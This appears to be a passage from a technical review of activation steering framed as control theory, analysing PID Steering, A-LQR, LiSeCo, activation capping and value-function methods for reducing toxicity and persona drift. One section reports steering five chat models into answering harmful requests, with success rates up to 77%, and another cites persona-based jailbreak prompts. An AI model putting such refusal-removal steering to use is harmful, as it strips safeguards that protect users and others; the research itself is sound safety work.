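A cruise control can take a minute to settle because the journey lasts for hours, but a forward pass through Gemma-2-2B has only 26 layers. In the worked case, the controller with the integral term stays within 0.1 of zero only from layer 15 onwards, even with a constant disturbance. If w rose from 1 to 2 at layer 16, the stored sum would have to grow from 10 to 20 with few layers left. Nguyen and colleagues write that, because depth is finite and nobody knows at which layer the error will settle, it is desirable to reduce the error quickly without much overshoot.

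For a proportional controller, their analysis also gives a limit that holds at every layer and allows the disturbance to change:

|e(k)| ≤ qᵏ · |e(0)| + w_max / (1 − q),

where w_max is the largest disturbance and q is a bound on how much of the error survives one corrected layer. With q = 0.5 and w_max = 1, an initial error of 8 can be no larger than 3 after three layers and no larger than about 2 after ten. For a network of ordinary depth, such a limit is more informative than a statement about the distant end of an infinite sequence.

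Nguyen and colleagues tested these predictions on a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and on the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At each measuring point, they took the dot product of the averaged error with the initial averaged error to measure how much of the original gap remained in its original direction. They report that this value levelled off above zero with the proportional controller. With an integral term, it reached zero after dipping far below it, and a derivative term made the dip much shallower.

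The random model has unusually many layers over which a controller can settle, and no trained behaviour to steer. Nguyen and colleagues plot about 250 measuring points for it, compared with about 70 for Qwen2.5-3B. The deep dip seems to be in the random model's plot, since the axis labels for Qwen2.5-3B start at zero. The dot product of the initial and later errors can also be near zero because the error has changed direction, even if it hasn't shrunk. If the initial error is (3, 0) and a later one is (0, 5), their dot product is zero although the later error is longer.

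### Effects on toxic text

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the vectors change what a model writes, using 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings for testing whether models continue them offensively. They repeated the experiment ten times on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, counted the toxic continuations, and Llama3-8B-Instruct judged them separately. The PID version in this experiment adds integral and derivative terms to sequential Mean-AcT.

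| Toxic continuations (%) | Gemma2-2B, classifier | Gemma2-2B, judge | Llama3-8B, classifier | Llama3-8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 ± 0.32 | 13.42 ± 1.08 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.20 ± 0.25 | 5.35 ± 0.50 | 1.82 ± 0.36 | 6.70 ± 0.58 |
| Mean-AcT, all layers at once | 1.12 ± 0.23 | 5.20 ± 0.42 | 1.78 ± 0.33 | 6.56 ± 0.54 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 3.23 ± 0.44 | 1.21 ± 0.41 | 5.09 ± 0.64 |
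| PID Steering, sequential | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 2.90 ± 0.55 | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 4.36 ± 0.81 |

Most of the reduction in classifier toxicity requires no feedback. Mean-AcT with all layers computed at once accounts for 83% of the total reduction on Gemma2-2B and 79% on Llama3-8B, and contrastive activation addition does almost as well. Sequential calibration adds 12% and 11%, and the integral and derivative terms add the remaining 5% and 10%.

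That last step is small in absolute terms. On Gemma2-2B, it reduces toxic continuations from about seven per thousand to about five. The spreads of sequential Mean-AcT and PID Steering overlap on both models, for both the classifier and the judge, but the difference could still be real. If the ± values are standard deviations over the ten runs, the classifier averages differ by about 1.8 standard errors on Gemma2-2B, which is weak evidence of a difference, and by about 2.4 on Llama3-8B, which is moderate evidence.

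The difference between the methods is clearer with a second judge, the larger model QVQ-72B-Preview. On Gemma-2-2B, it rated 3.70 ± 0.14% of continuations as toxic with sequential Mean-AcT and 3.40 ± 0.04% with PID Steering. On Llama3-8B, the rates were 5.73 ± 0.05% and 4.90 ± 0.14%. All these comparisons favour PID Steering, so it probably gave a modest improvement in this experiment. The improvement may not be robust, since PID Steering was no longer ahead of Mean-AcT on Gemma-2-2B when Skifstad and colleagues later re-ran both methods.

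In Nguyen and colleagues' results, toxicity fell by a factor of 8.2 for Gemma2-2B and 8.1 for Llama3-8B according to the classifier, and by factors of about 4.6 and 3.4 according to the Llama judge. They claim that toxicity fell as much as eightfold on both models by both measures, but their figures support this only for the classifier.

PID Steering somewhat reduced the models' fluency and knowledge. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose on Wikipedia sentences from 13.98 to 15.22 for Gemma2-2B and from 9.06 to 9.56 for Llama3-8B. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with Mistral-7B, rose from 6.68 to 7.02 for Gemma2-2B and from 5.68 to 6.08 for Llama3-8B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma2-2B and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama3-8B. Sequential Mean-AcT had similar effects, but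 it did slightly better than PID Steering on all three measures for Gemma2-2B. For Llama3-8B, it did better only on the perplexity of the generated text.

The integral term can make a correction larger. In the worked case, the correction at layer 2 is 1.75 with the proportional term alone and 2.65 with the integral term added. Sequential Mean-AcT might therefore achieve some of the same reduction at a higher strength. A fairer comparison would raise its strength until both methods had the same perplexity, but the results include only one setting per method.

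Nguyen and colleagues did vary the strength in an experiment with FLUX.1-schnell, an image generator. They computed vectors for "cyberpunk" and "steampunk" styles from 2,048 image captions and tested them on 512 others. At strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, PID Steering produced more of the style than Mean-AcT, and its images matched their captions slightly less well. Both differences could also arise if PID Steering simply changed the activations more at the same nominal strength.

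One method in the toxicity results, Linear-AcT, also from Rodriguez and colleagues, makes a change that depends on the live activation. It applies an affine map, which rescales the activation and adds a constant. With sequential calibration, it left 1.00% toxic continuations on Gemma2-2B and 1.68% on Llama3-8B, more than sequential Mean-AcT on both. These results don't test feedback control, because Linear-AcT has no target value and computes no error for the current prompt, but they do show that making a correction depend on the input is not enough to improve it.

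### Is it closed loop?

Nguyen and colleagues call PID Steering a closed-loop design, but Skifstad and colleagues count it as open loop because it relies on "offline-computed control signals".

The argument for calling the method closed loop depends on how it is calibrated. In the sequential procedure, the correction at layer 10 changes the averaged activation at layer 11, and the procedure measures that activation to compute the next correction. This is a feedback loop in the ordinary engineering sense, and the error equation describes it. The argument doesn't apply to the version that computes the corrections for all layers at once. That version measures errors in unsteered runs, so no correction affects a later measurement, and the integral term is only a weighted sum of vectors from different layers.

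After calibration, the additive rule h′ = h + αu(k) uses the vector stored for each layer, which is the same for every prompt. By the change-the-prompt test from the first section, the method is therefore open loop in use. It is like recording a cruise control's throttle at every kilometre of one representative trip, then replaying the recording on other days without checking the speed. The recording accounts for the hills on the route but not for a headwind or a heavier load.

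In the worked case, the sequential proportional controller stores corrections of 4, 2.5, 1.75 and so on, computed from prompts with an average starting error of 8. Suppose two new prompts start with errors of 12 and 4, and the layers affect them as they affected the average. The stored corrections bring their errors to 6 and −2, whereas a controller with the same gain that measured each prompt's error live would bring both to 2. Adding an integral term removes the steady-state error from the average, but the stored corrections still leave the two prompts 8 apart, with errors of 4 and −4. Live measurement with an integral term would bring both errors to zero.

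Nguyen and colleagues also allow the stored vector to be used for directional ablation, h′ = h − u(u·h), which does count as closed loop by the same test. But the feedback comes from the ablation rule and would be present with any vector, including a plain difference of means.

The ablation formula removes exactly the component along u only if u has length one. If a PID correction has a length of 1.5, the formula removes 1.5² = 2.25 times the component, and a projection of 4 becomes −5. Scaling u to length one avoids this but discards the size of the correction that the PID formula computed, so the gains affect only which direction is removed.

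*Closing the Loop*, a later paper on steering a model that generates symbolic music, calls the two kinds of controller "Spatial PID" and "Temporal PID". It describes Temporal PID as a closed-loop controller that adjusts the steering strength at every generation step.

The toxicity experiment used the additive rule, so every prompt received the same stored vectors, and the choice of name makes little difference to the interpretation. None of these methods measured the prompts it was steering, so the fall from 1.12% to 0.68% and then to 0.51% on Gemma2-2B can only have come from better-computed vectors.

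## Correcting each layer from its live activation

PID Steering takes all its measurements before anyone uses the steered model. Activation-LQR, or A-LQR, reads the activation at every layer while the model processes a prompt, and uses each reading to set the size of a correction. Skifstad and colleagues released the method in April 2026 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. A-LQR also uses a linear model of the layers to compute the size and direction of each correction. Either the live measurement or the linear model could improve the results, and the formula that runs during generation separates the two.

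### A linear model of each layer

The model consists of the layers' Jacobians, the same matrices that carried averaged errors from one layer to the next in the previous section. A Jacobian's entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th output number per unit change in the j-th input number. For example, if activations had only two numbers and a layer's Jacobian had the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), changing the input by (2, 0) would change the output by (2, 1). Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 numbers, so each Jacobian has almost 17 million entries.

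A-LQR corrects only the activation of the latest token. Its Jacobians describe how that activation depends on its own value one layer earlier, while the activations of all other tokens stay constant. Skifstad and colleagues compute the Jacobian A(k) of layer k at h̄(k), the mean activation over examples of the wanted behaviour. If δ(k) = h(k) − h̄(k) is the deviation of the current activation from that mean, then

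δ(k+1) ≈ A(k) · δ(k) + u(k).

The controller reads the activation before layer k and adds the correction u(k) after that layer. If it read and corrected the activation at the same point, it would not need a model of the layer. But the smallest correction that reaches the target, (s* − s)v̂, would then remove the whole error at every layer, even when that takes a large change. A-LQR is meant to reach the target with smaller corrections spread over several layers, so it has to predict how each layer changes an error.

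### Weighing the error against the size of the correction

The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is a standard method from control engineering that dates from around 1960. It assumes linear dynamics like the equation above and finds the corrections that minimise a total cost:

J = δ(T)ᵀ Q_T δ(T) + Σ [δ(k)ᵀ Q δ(k) + u(k)ᵀ R u(k)],

where the sum runs over all layers before the last layer T. With one number per layer, each term in the sum is Q times the squared error plus R times the squared correction. A large Q makes errors expensive, a large R makes corrections expensive, and Q_T sets the price of an error at the end. Because the costs are squares, two corrections of 2 cost half as much as a single correction of 4, which favours spreading the work.

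How much an error at layer 10 matters depends on what layers 11 and onwards will do with it, so the calculation starts at the end. It keeps track of a matrix S(k), defined so that δᵀS(k)δ is the lowest total cost still achievable from layer k with an error of δ. The Riccati recursion computes it as follows:

1. At the last layer, set S(T) = Q_T.
2. Go back one layer and compute the gain K(k) = [S(k+1) + R]⁻¹ S(k+1) A(k).
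3. Compute S(k) = Q + A(k)ᵀ [S(k+1) − S(k+1) (S(k+1) + R)⁻¹ S(k+1)] A(k).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first layer.

The best correction at each layer is then u(k) = −K(k)δ(k).

In the simplest case, every layer passes a single number on unchanged, so A = 1, and Q, R and the final weight are also 1. The recursion starts from S = 1, which gives the last correction a gain of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Step 3 gives S = 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 1.5, so the gain one layer earlier is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Repeating step 3 gives S = 1 + 1.5 − 2.25/2.5 = 1.6, so the gain one layer before that is 1.6/2.6 ≈ 0.615.

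| Layers before the end | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with R = 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.615 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Gain with R = 4 | 0.2 | 0.310 | 0.359 | 0.379 | 0.390 |

The gains fall towards the last layers because an error left there is penalized over fewer remaining layers. Quadrupling the penalty on corrections lowers the long-run gain from 0.618 to 0.39.

With three corrections left and R = 1, an initial error of 8 falls to 3.1, then 1.2, then 0.6, for a total cost of about 103. The total would be 128 if the first correction removed the whole error, and 256 with no corrections.

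The Jacobian matters when layers change the error on their own. If every layer halved the error (A = 0.5), the long-run gain with Q = R = 1 would be only 0.27, because much of the error would disappear without correction. If every layer increased it by half (A = 1.5), the gain would be 1.09. A PID rule with fixed gains would use the same gains in both cases.

But LQR has no integral term. If each layer also pushed the signal 1 unit away from its target, as in the previous section's worked case, the error would settle at 1/0.618 ≈ 1.6 with R = 1 and at about 2.6 with R = 4. Smaller corrections therefore leave a larger steady-state error.

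### One live number per layer

A-LQR does not apply the gain to the full deviation δ(k). It uses only the error along the steering direction, measured against the layer-scaled target s*_k from the section on signals:

u(k) = (s*_k − v̂_k·h(k)) · K(k)v̂_k

For a given behaviour, v̂_k and K(k) are fixed before the model sees a prompt, so their product K(k)v̂_k is a fixed vector for each layer. Only the error that multiplies this vector depends on the live activation. If two prompts have errors of 6 and 2 at some layer, A-LQR shifts both activations in the same direction, but three times as far for the first. If the projection is above the target, the error is negative and the correction reverses direction.

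A-LQR is closed loop by the change-the-prompt test, and also in the stricter sense that the activation measured at each layer includes the effects of corrections at earlier layers. But feedback sets only the strength and sign of each correction. The direction is fixed, as in activation addition, and Skifstad and colleagues compute it in advance.

That calculation changes the steering vector in two ways, as one can see by writing out the gain:

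K(k)v̂_k = [S(k+1) + R]⁻¹ S(k+1) · A(k)v̂_k

The last factor, A(k)v̂_k, is the steering direction after it has passed through the layer. The factor before it scales this vector down, more strongly in directions where an error leads to only a small penalty in later layers. When R is close to zero, the scaling disappears and the correction is the error times A(k)v̂_k. To a first approximation, adding this correction after the layer has the same effect as adding the smallest correction before the layer.

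In the earlier two-number example, the direction (1, 0) leaves the layer as (1, 0.5). If S and R are both the identity matrix, K(k)v̂_k is half of that output, (0.5, 0.25), and an error of 4 produces a correction of (2, 1), which points about 27 degrees away from the original direction. The correction includes the second coordinate because the layer turns a shortfall in the first coordinate into a shortfall in both.

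Layers in trained models rotate directions as well as stretch them. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed exact Jacobians for 1,000 samples and found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian form complex pairs, in every layer of all three models it examined. Each pair corresponds to a rotation within a plane. The scalar case above can't include rotation, so it shows how LQR sets the strength of a correction but not its direction.

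Because the live part is one number, its contribution is simple to test. One could record the average error at each layer on calibration prompts, then add that average times K(k)v̂_k at that layer on every later prompt. This would keep the regulator's directions but remove the live measurement. Skifstad and colleagues compare A-LQR with seven other steering methods and with S-PID, a controller of their own, but not with this fixed version of A-LQR.

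The full matrix K(k) is still useful for steering more than one behaviour. If Q and R don't favour particular directions, the gains don't depend on v̂_k, so the same matrices work for any new steering direction. Skifstad and colleagues also steered Llama-3-8B towards football and church at once, with a separate error for each. When they raised λ, which scales all the targets, from 0.5 to 2.5, the share of stories about football rose from 14% to 90% and the share about church from 2% to 62%.

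### The same live error with a PID rule

S-PID (Setpoint-PID) is a comparison method that Skifstad and colleagues built to test their live error signal without the regulator. It measures the same error, s*_k − v̂_k·h(k), during generation and feeds it to the PID formula from the first section. In the simplest form, the correction is the formula's output multiplied by v̂_k.

Unlike PID Steering, S-PID adjusts to the current prompt. Because it uses past errors, it can remove a steady-state error that A-LQR, which doesn't use them, leaves. But unlike A-LQR, it has no model of the layers, so it can't adjust in advance for a layer that will shrink or enlarge the error.

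Both methods measure the same live signal, so differences in their results reflect how they turn the error into a correction. In tests on toxic prompts at equal λ, S-PID reduced toxicity more at low targets, while A-LQR kept the text coherent at higher ones. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the layers leads to better corrections when the target is extreme. But the same λ doesn't guarantee the same amount of steering, because A-LQR is designed to stop short of its target when reaching it would require large corrections. At λ = 2, it may change the activations no more than S-PID does at a lower setting.

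Neither A-LQR nor S-PID was consistently better in a test on refusal. Skifstad and colleagues used each method to try to make five chat models answer 104 harmful requests, and counted a success only if the answer addressed the request. A-LQR succeeded more often on two models and less often on three, and the success rates never differed by more than 9 percentage points.

Applying the correction at every token position made a much larger difference. A variant called A-LQR+ uses the same gain matrices but measures a separate error at each position. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the success rate from 14% to 77%, compared with 16% for S-PID at the last token. Skifstad and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better representation of the behaviour, not to the control method. Their preprint's abstract listed refusal among the behaviours that A-LQR controls, but the abstract of the ICML version does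 not.

### Can every prompt share one set of Jacobians?

Computing new Jacobians for every token would be far too slow. A-LQR computes one set in advance and reuses the resulting gains for all prompts, which assumes that a layer's Jacobian changes little from one prompt to another.

This assumption is stronger than the name "local linearity" may suggest. Any smooth function is nearly linear for small enough changes around a point, but the slope can differ between points. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to find a linear map that reproduces a language model's output for one input sequence. Each sequence gets its own map, so the result doesn't show that a map from one prompt would work for another.

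Skifstad and colleagues tested the stronger assumption on Gemma-2-2B by computing 50 Jacobians at each layer and comparing every pair. They scored each pair using the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a set of input directions, the output direction the matrix maps each one to, and the factor by which it stretches each one. The score compares the output directions that have the largest stretch factors in each matrix. It is 1 if these directions and their relative factors match, and 0 if the directions are perpendicular.

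For unrelated prompts, the similarity between Jacobians reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts that all concerned clouds, it was more even across layers, with values around 0.5 in the middle. In both cases, the similarity was clearly higher than for random matrices. Skifstad and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B and two Llama models. When they mixed computer code with Japanese text or adversarial prompts, the Jacobians were still similar across groups, but less so than within a group.

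The shared Jacobians are therefore least accurate in the middle layers, where Billa succeeded in steering refusal. Jacobians with an average score of 0.5 are far from interchangeable.

The score also compares only the directions that come out of a layer, while A-LQR depends on the input directions that produce them too. Suppose one Jacobian maps (1, 0) to (3, 0) and (0, 1) to zero, while another maps (0, 1) to (3, 0) and (1, 0) to zero. Their strongest output directions are identical, so they get a perfect score. But for a steering direction of (1, 0), the first gives A·v̂ = (3, 0) and the second gives zero. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), whose method Skifstad and colleagues adapted, considers the alignment of both left (output) and right (input) singular vectors.

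Real Jacobians can't differ this completely, because the residual stream makes each one the identity matrix plus the layer's own contribution. A·v̂ therefore always includes v̂, and only the layer's contribution can be wrong for a new prompt. If that contribution is small, reusing the Jacobians does little harm, but the corrections then differ little from plain multiples of v̂.

Comparing whole matrices would be more conclusive. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this for a video generator in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, measuring the size of the difference between Jacobians from 20 prompts. The differences were much smaller than those between random matrices. This is a weak test, because all the Jacobians share an identity part that would make them more alike than random matrices even if the layers' own contributions were unrelated.

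### The tracking-error bound and the controller it covers

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the steered activation can stray from the mean trajectory, the sequence of mean activations h̄(k) through the layers. They assume a controller that corrects the full deviation, u(k) = −K(k)δ(k), and obtain

‖δ(k)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k,1)‖ · ‖δ(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(k,i+1)‖ · (‖ε(i)‖ + ½L(i)‖δ(i)‖²),

where the sum covers all layers i before k. The matrix Φ(k,j) is the product of A − K over layers j to k−1, so it describes how much of a deviation survives the corrections. The term ε(i) is needed because the mean of a layer's outputs is not the output for the mean input. L(i) limits how fast the layer's Jacobian changes, so the last term covers the error from treating the layer as linear.

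With A = 1 and the long-run gain of 0.618, each layer passes on 0.382 of the deviation. If ε is zero and L is 0.02, a deviation of 8 is at most 3.7 after one layer and 1.5 after two. If L is 0.2, the limits are 9.5 and 12.6. The bound therefore guarantees that errors shrink only when the layers are close enough to linear over the whole range of deviations.

A-LQR runs a different controller from the one in its proof. In the theorem, δz is the full deviation from the mean trajectory, but the paper's run-time rule uses δz for only the part of the error along v̂, so the controller does not correct deviations perpendicular to v̂.

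This can change the outcome. Suppose a prompt's activation falls short of the mean trajectory by 2 along v̂ and by 5 along a perpendicular direction. Each layer passes both shortfalls to the next and adds 0.4 times the perpendicular shortfall to the shortfall along v̂. The gain is one half in every direction, and the mean trajectory is exactly on target.

| Shortfall along v̂ at layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Many |
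|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the full deviation | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Correcting only along v̂ | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 4 |

The full controller removes the perpendicular shortfall, so the shortfall eventually stops contributing to the signal. The run-time rule leaves this shortfall in place, and the error along v̂ doubles.

The full controller also corrects the perpendicular part of an activation, which includes what the prompt is about, so it would pull a question about gardening and a question about tax towards the same average activation. The run-time rule is better suited to steering, but it needs its own bound. The same derivation works with A − K·v̂v̂ᵀ in place of A − K, again assuming that the mean trajectory is on target. Because the subtracted matrix acts on only one direction, most of a deviation would pass through a layer close to the identity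 at nearly full size.

The paper's second result, a bound on the error along v̂, also depends on that assumption. Its proof requires the mean trajectory to have the target projection at every layer, but each target is λ times the distance between the two groups' means. As the section on signals showed, the λ that sets the target to the wanted average depends on where both groups lie. If that λ differs between layers, no single value makes the targets match the mean trajectory at every layer.

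Skifstad and colleagues also used the full controller to test the bound. They recorded the activations for one prompt and used LQR to make the activations for another prompt follow them. In ten such runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. They estimated L from the largest nonlinear error in sampled runs, so if the sampled runs were these same ten, the bound would be guaranteed to hold. The bound was looser for adversarial prompts and Japanese inputs, but the measured deviation remained stable.

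This is evidence that LQR can control a language model's activations despite the approximations, but it doesn't guarantee that A-LQR keeps a behaviour's signal near its target.

### Memory, speed and tuning

Computing the Jacobians takes a lot of memory. For Qwen2.5-14B, the direct method needed 13 GB on top of the model's 26 GB. An alternative whose memory use grows more slowly builds each Jacobian from products with individual vectors, and it needed 4 GB on top of 13.6 GB for the same model. Skifstad and colleagues put the typical increase at about 30%, but their figures for Llama-3.1-70B, 28 GB on top of 41 GB, are closer to 70%. The time to run the Riccati recursion on a CPU grows with the cube of the activation's length, so an activation twice as long takes eight times as long to process. Both computations are done once, before generation.

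During generation, the gain matrices take up another 2 GB of memory for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.2 GB for Qwen2.5-32B. For a single behaviour, storing the vector K(k)v̂_k instead of the matrix K(k) would give the same corrections and reduce the 2 GB to about half a megabyte.

Storing vectors might not make the method much faster. On one graphics card, Llama-3-8B produced 47 tokens per second without steering, 48 with activation addition, 34 with A-LQR and 35 with S-PID. S-PID needs no gain matrices, so multiplying by them can account for only a small part of A-LQR's slowdown.

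Tuning may be the greater burden in practice, because a user has to choose λ, Q, R and the final weight Q_T. Only the ratios between Q, R and Q_T matter, since multiplying all three by the same number leaves the gains unchanged. Skifstad and colleagues found that raising Q strengthened the steering at every λ they tried, but soon made the text incoherent. They chose the weights by experiment on toxicity and reused them for truthfulness and for steering towards concepts. The gains are optimal only for the chosen objective function, which measures changes to activations and doesn't account for damage to the text.

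Memory becomes the main obstacle in larger systems. In the video generator that Hong and colleagues steered, one activation has about 88 million numbers and a full Jacobian would take more than 30 petabytes of memory, so they apply the same rule to projections onto 64 directions. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) apply a similar reduction to robot controllers that predict future states along with actions. They found that two of the three models they examined were much easier to steer than the third.

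## Intervening only when a limit is crossed

A-LQR and S-PID pull the signal towards a target, so they lower it when it is above the target as well as raising it when it is below. But someone who wants to stop a model from insulting people needs only a limit, not an exact level of politeness. Several methods therefore correct the activation only when the signal leaves a permitted region.

The two prompts from the first section had projections of 2 and 6. If the lowest permitted projection is 5, the controller raises the first to 5 and leaves the second at 6. A fixed vector that raised the first to 5 would also raise the second to 9, although the second needed no correction. The controller avoids this because it measures each prompt's projection.

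### LiSeCo's linear limit

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, mark the permitted region with a linear probe at each layer. To limit toxicity, they had an existing classifier rate 30,000 online comments, and trained each probe on most of them to reproduce the ratings from the model's activations. The probe computes a score w·h, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. If c is the highest permitted score, the correction is

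h′ = h − [(w·h − c) / |w|²] · w  if w·h > c,

and h′ = h otherwise. A lower limit works the same way. This is the smallest correction from the section on signals, with the nearest edge of the region as its target.

If w = (3, 4), the limit is 5 and the activation h is (3, 4), then the score is 9 + 16 = 25, which is 20 above the limit. Since |w|² is also 25, the controller subtracts 20/25 = 0.8 times w, or (2.4, 3.2). The corrected activation is (0.6, 0.8), and its score is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is at the limit. An activation of (1, 0) has a score of 3, so the controller leaves it unchanged.

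The user states the limit as a probability p, but the formula uses the corresponding score, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about −5.3 for p = 0.005. The paper's appendix restates the formula with the sigmoid in place of its inverse. A program that followed the appendix would set the limit at a probability of about 0.62 instead of 0.005.

Each correction is the smallest possible at its own layer, but the total across layers may not be. A slightly larger correction at one layer might make several later ones unnecessary. Cheng and Amo Alonso start with the problem of minimizing the total, then treat each layer separately because solving the full problem would require computing gradients in every forward pass. The simplified method requires one projection per layer.

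### What the guarantee covers

After the correction, the probe's score is within its limits at every steered layer. This follows from the algebra for any prompt, and the scores Cheng and Amo Alonso measured on three models agree with it. They also show that the text would be within limits if, at every possible activation, each probe matched the rating the classifier would give the model's output, but they acknowledge that this rarely holds.

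Their results show that controlling the score does not fully control the text. Tightening the limit steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative text, but even extreme limits did not eliminate it. Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to how well the text would follow the score. The toxicity probes were about 90% accurate and the sentiment probes about 80%, yet changing the limit moved sentiment over a wider range than toxicity.

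In another test, LiSeCo was used to make models continue English text in Spanish. When it corrected only the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a language classifier put the average probability that the output was Spanish at 0.40. When it corrected every layer from layer 8 onwards, the average was 0.99. The last layer's probe score was within its limits in both cases.

A probe can also fail on text unlike its training data. For Gemma-2-2B, the average probability of Spanish was 0.91 on text similar to the training data, 0.61 on European parliamentary proceedings and 0.29 on computer code. The model often produced French or Portuguese instead, because the probe was trained only to separate Spanish from English. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did better on code, averaging 0.89 and 0.93.

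Leaving good activations alone seems to keep the text natural. On prompts that the unsteered models already continued safely, LiSeCo barely changed the perplexity, while activation addition and a safety instruction in the prompt both made the text less natural. However, LiSeCo's best setting for reducing toxicity had a limit of p = 0.005, so it corrected even an activation with a 1% probability of toxicity.

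The comparison with activation addition doesn't show how much of LiSeCo's advantage comes from the limit. LiSeCo's directions came from about 24,000 rated comments, while the fixed vector came from one pair of words, "toxicity" and "kindness", and was added at only the first token position. As with A-LQR, a fairer test would replace the live corrections with their average at each layer.

### Activation capping

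Activation capping applies a one-sided limit to a model's persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models answer 240 questions while playing 275 roles, and again in their usual persona. They subtracted the mean activation of the role-played answers from that of the usual answers to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A low projection onto this axis means the model has moved away from its trained persona.

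With v for this direction scaled to length one and τ for the lowest permitted projection, the rule is

h′ = h + max(τ − v·h, 0) · v.

Despite the name, τ is a floor. If τ is 10, a projection of 7 rises to 10 and a projection of 12 stays at 12.

Lu and colleagues tried setting the floor at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections in their recorded answers, and chose the 25th. Capping one layer had little useful effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that try to obtain harmful answers by giving the model a persona. Overall performance did not fall on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

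Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the models studied, so a 60% reduction still leaves a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using results from these same tests, so the effect may be smaller on new prompts. In a separate experiment, adding a fixed vector along the axis also reduced harmful answers significantly. But that experiment steered a single middle layer, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the floor.

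The floor lies close to the average projection of the models' ordinary answers. If the projections are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the floor, so capping often corrects a model that is behaving normally. Test scores stayed stable, so these needless corrections probably do little harm, perhaps because they are small.

The signal also measures distance from the usual persona rather than harm. Across many roles, the projection in one answer had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful responses in the next. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, so the floor corrects both, although the model answers harmful questions more often as a demon.

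A floor can also be wrong for a whole group of users. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in some language projects below the English floor, capping will correct it constantly. If the normal state projects far above the floor, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect.

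### Predicting where the text is heading

LiSeCo's probes score the current activation. A controller could act earlier if it could estimate from that activation how the rest of the answer will turn out. Control engineers call such an estimate a value function.

Kong and colleagues applied this idea to language models in RE-Control (NeurIPS 2024). *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) summarises the method. A small network learns to predict the final reward of an answer from the activation after the last layer. At each token, RE-Control moves this activation in small steps along the gradient of the prediction before the model generates the next token. It has no permitted region, so it adjusts the activation at every token. Since no layers follow, the adjustment can affect later text only through the token that the model generates.

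The network has to learn from finished answers and their rewards, and Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts for this. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which uses the same design, describes a network of three layers with inputs of 4,096 numbers, or about 34 million weights. By a rough count, one gradient step takes about 130 million arithmetic operations, 1% of a forward pass through a 7-billion-parameter model, so 200 steps per token would take about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

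*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents BRT-Align, which has a trigger for intervening. It uses reachability analysis, which engineers use to find the states from which an aircraft or a car will end up in danger. The safety margin ℓ is 0.5 minus a classifier's estimated probability that the text so far is offensive. The value V of a state is the lowest margin the text will reach from that state onward.

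| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the text is offensive | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Safety margin ℓ | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest margin from here on, V | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Margin at the end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In this invented example, V is already negative at the first token, two tokens before the offensive text. During generation the later margins are unknown, so a network has to estimate V from the activation at layer 20. One version of BRT-Align trains the network with the recursion

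V(t) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(t) + γ · min(ℓ(t), V(t+1)),

where γ is 0.99, so each value stays close to the lowest later margin. A simpler version trains it to predict only the margin at the end, and would miss the offensive passage in the example. The definition assumes that the model always picks its most probable token. With random sampling, one activation can lead to several different endings.

When V falls to a threshold or below, the controller tries random changes to the activation, each no larger than a set size R, and applies the one with the highest predicted value. This rule limits the size of the change but does not minimise it, although Karnik and Bansal call the change minimal. For Qwen2-1.5B they chose R = 100, while the longest activation at the controlled layer had a length of 80, so the correction could be larger than the activation itself. LiSeCo moves the activation only as far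 as the edge of the region.

Checking V takes about as much computation as one of RE-Control's gradient steps, and BRT-Align searches for a correction only when this check triggers the search. On Llama2-7b, BRT-Align took 0.9 seconds per answer, compared with 5.8 seconds for RE-Control. Both methods need a new value network for every language model.

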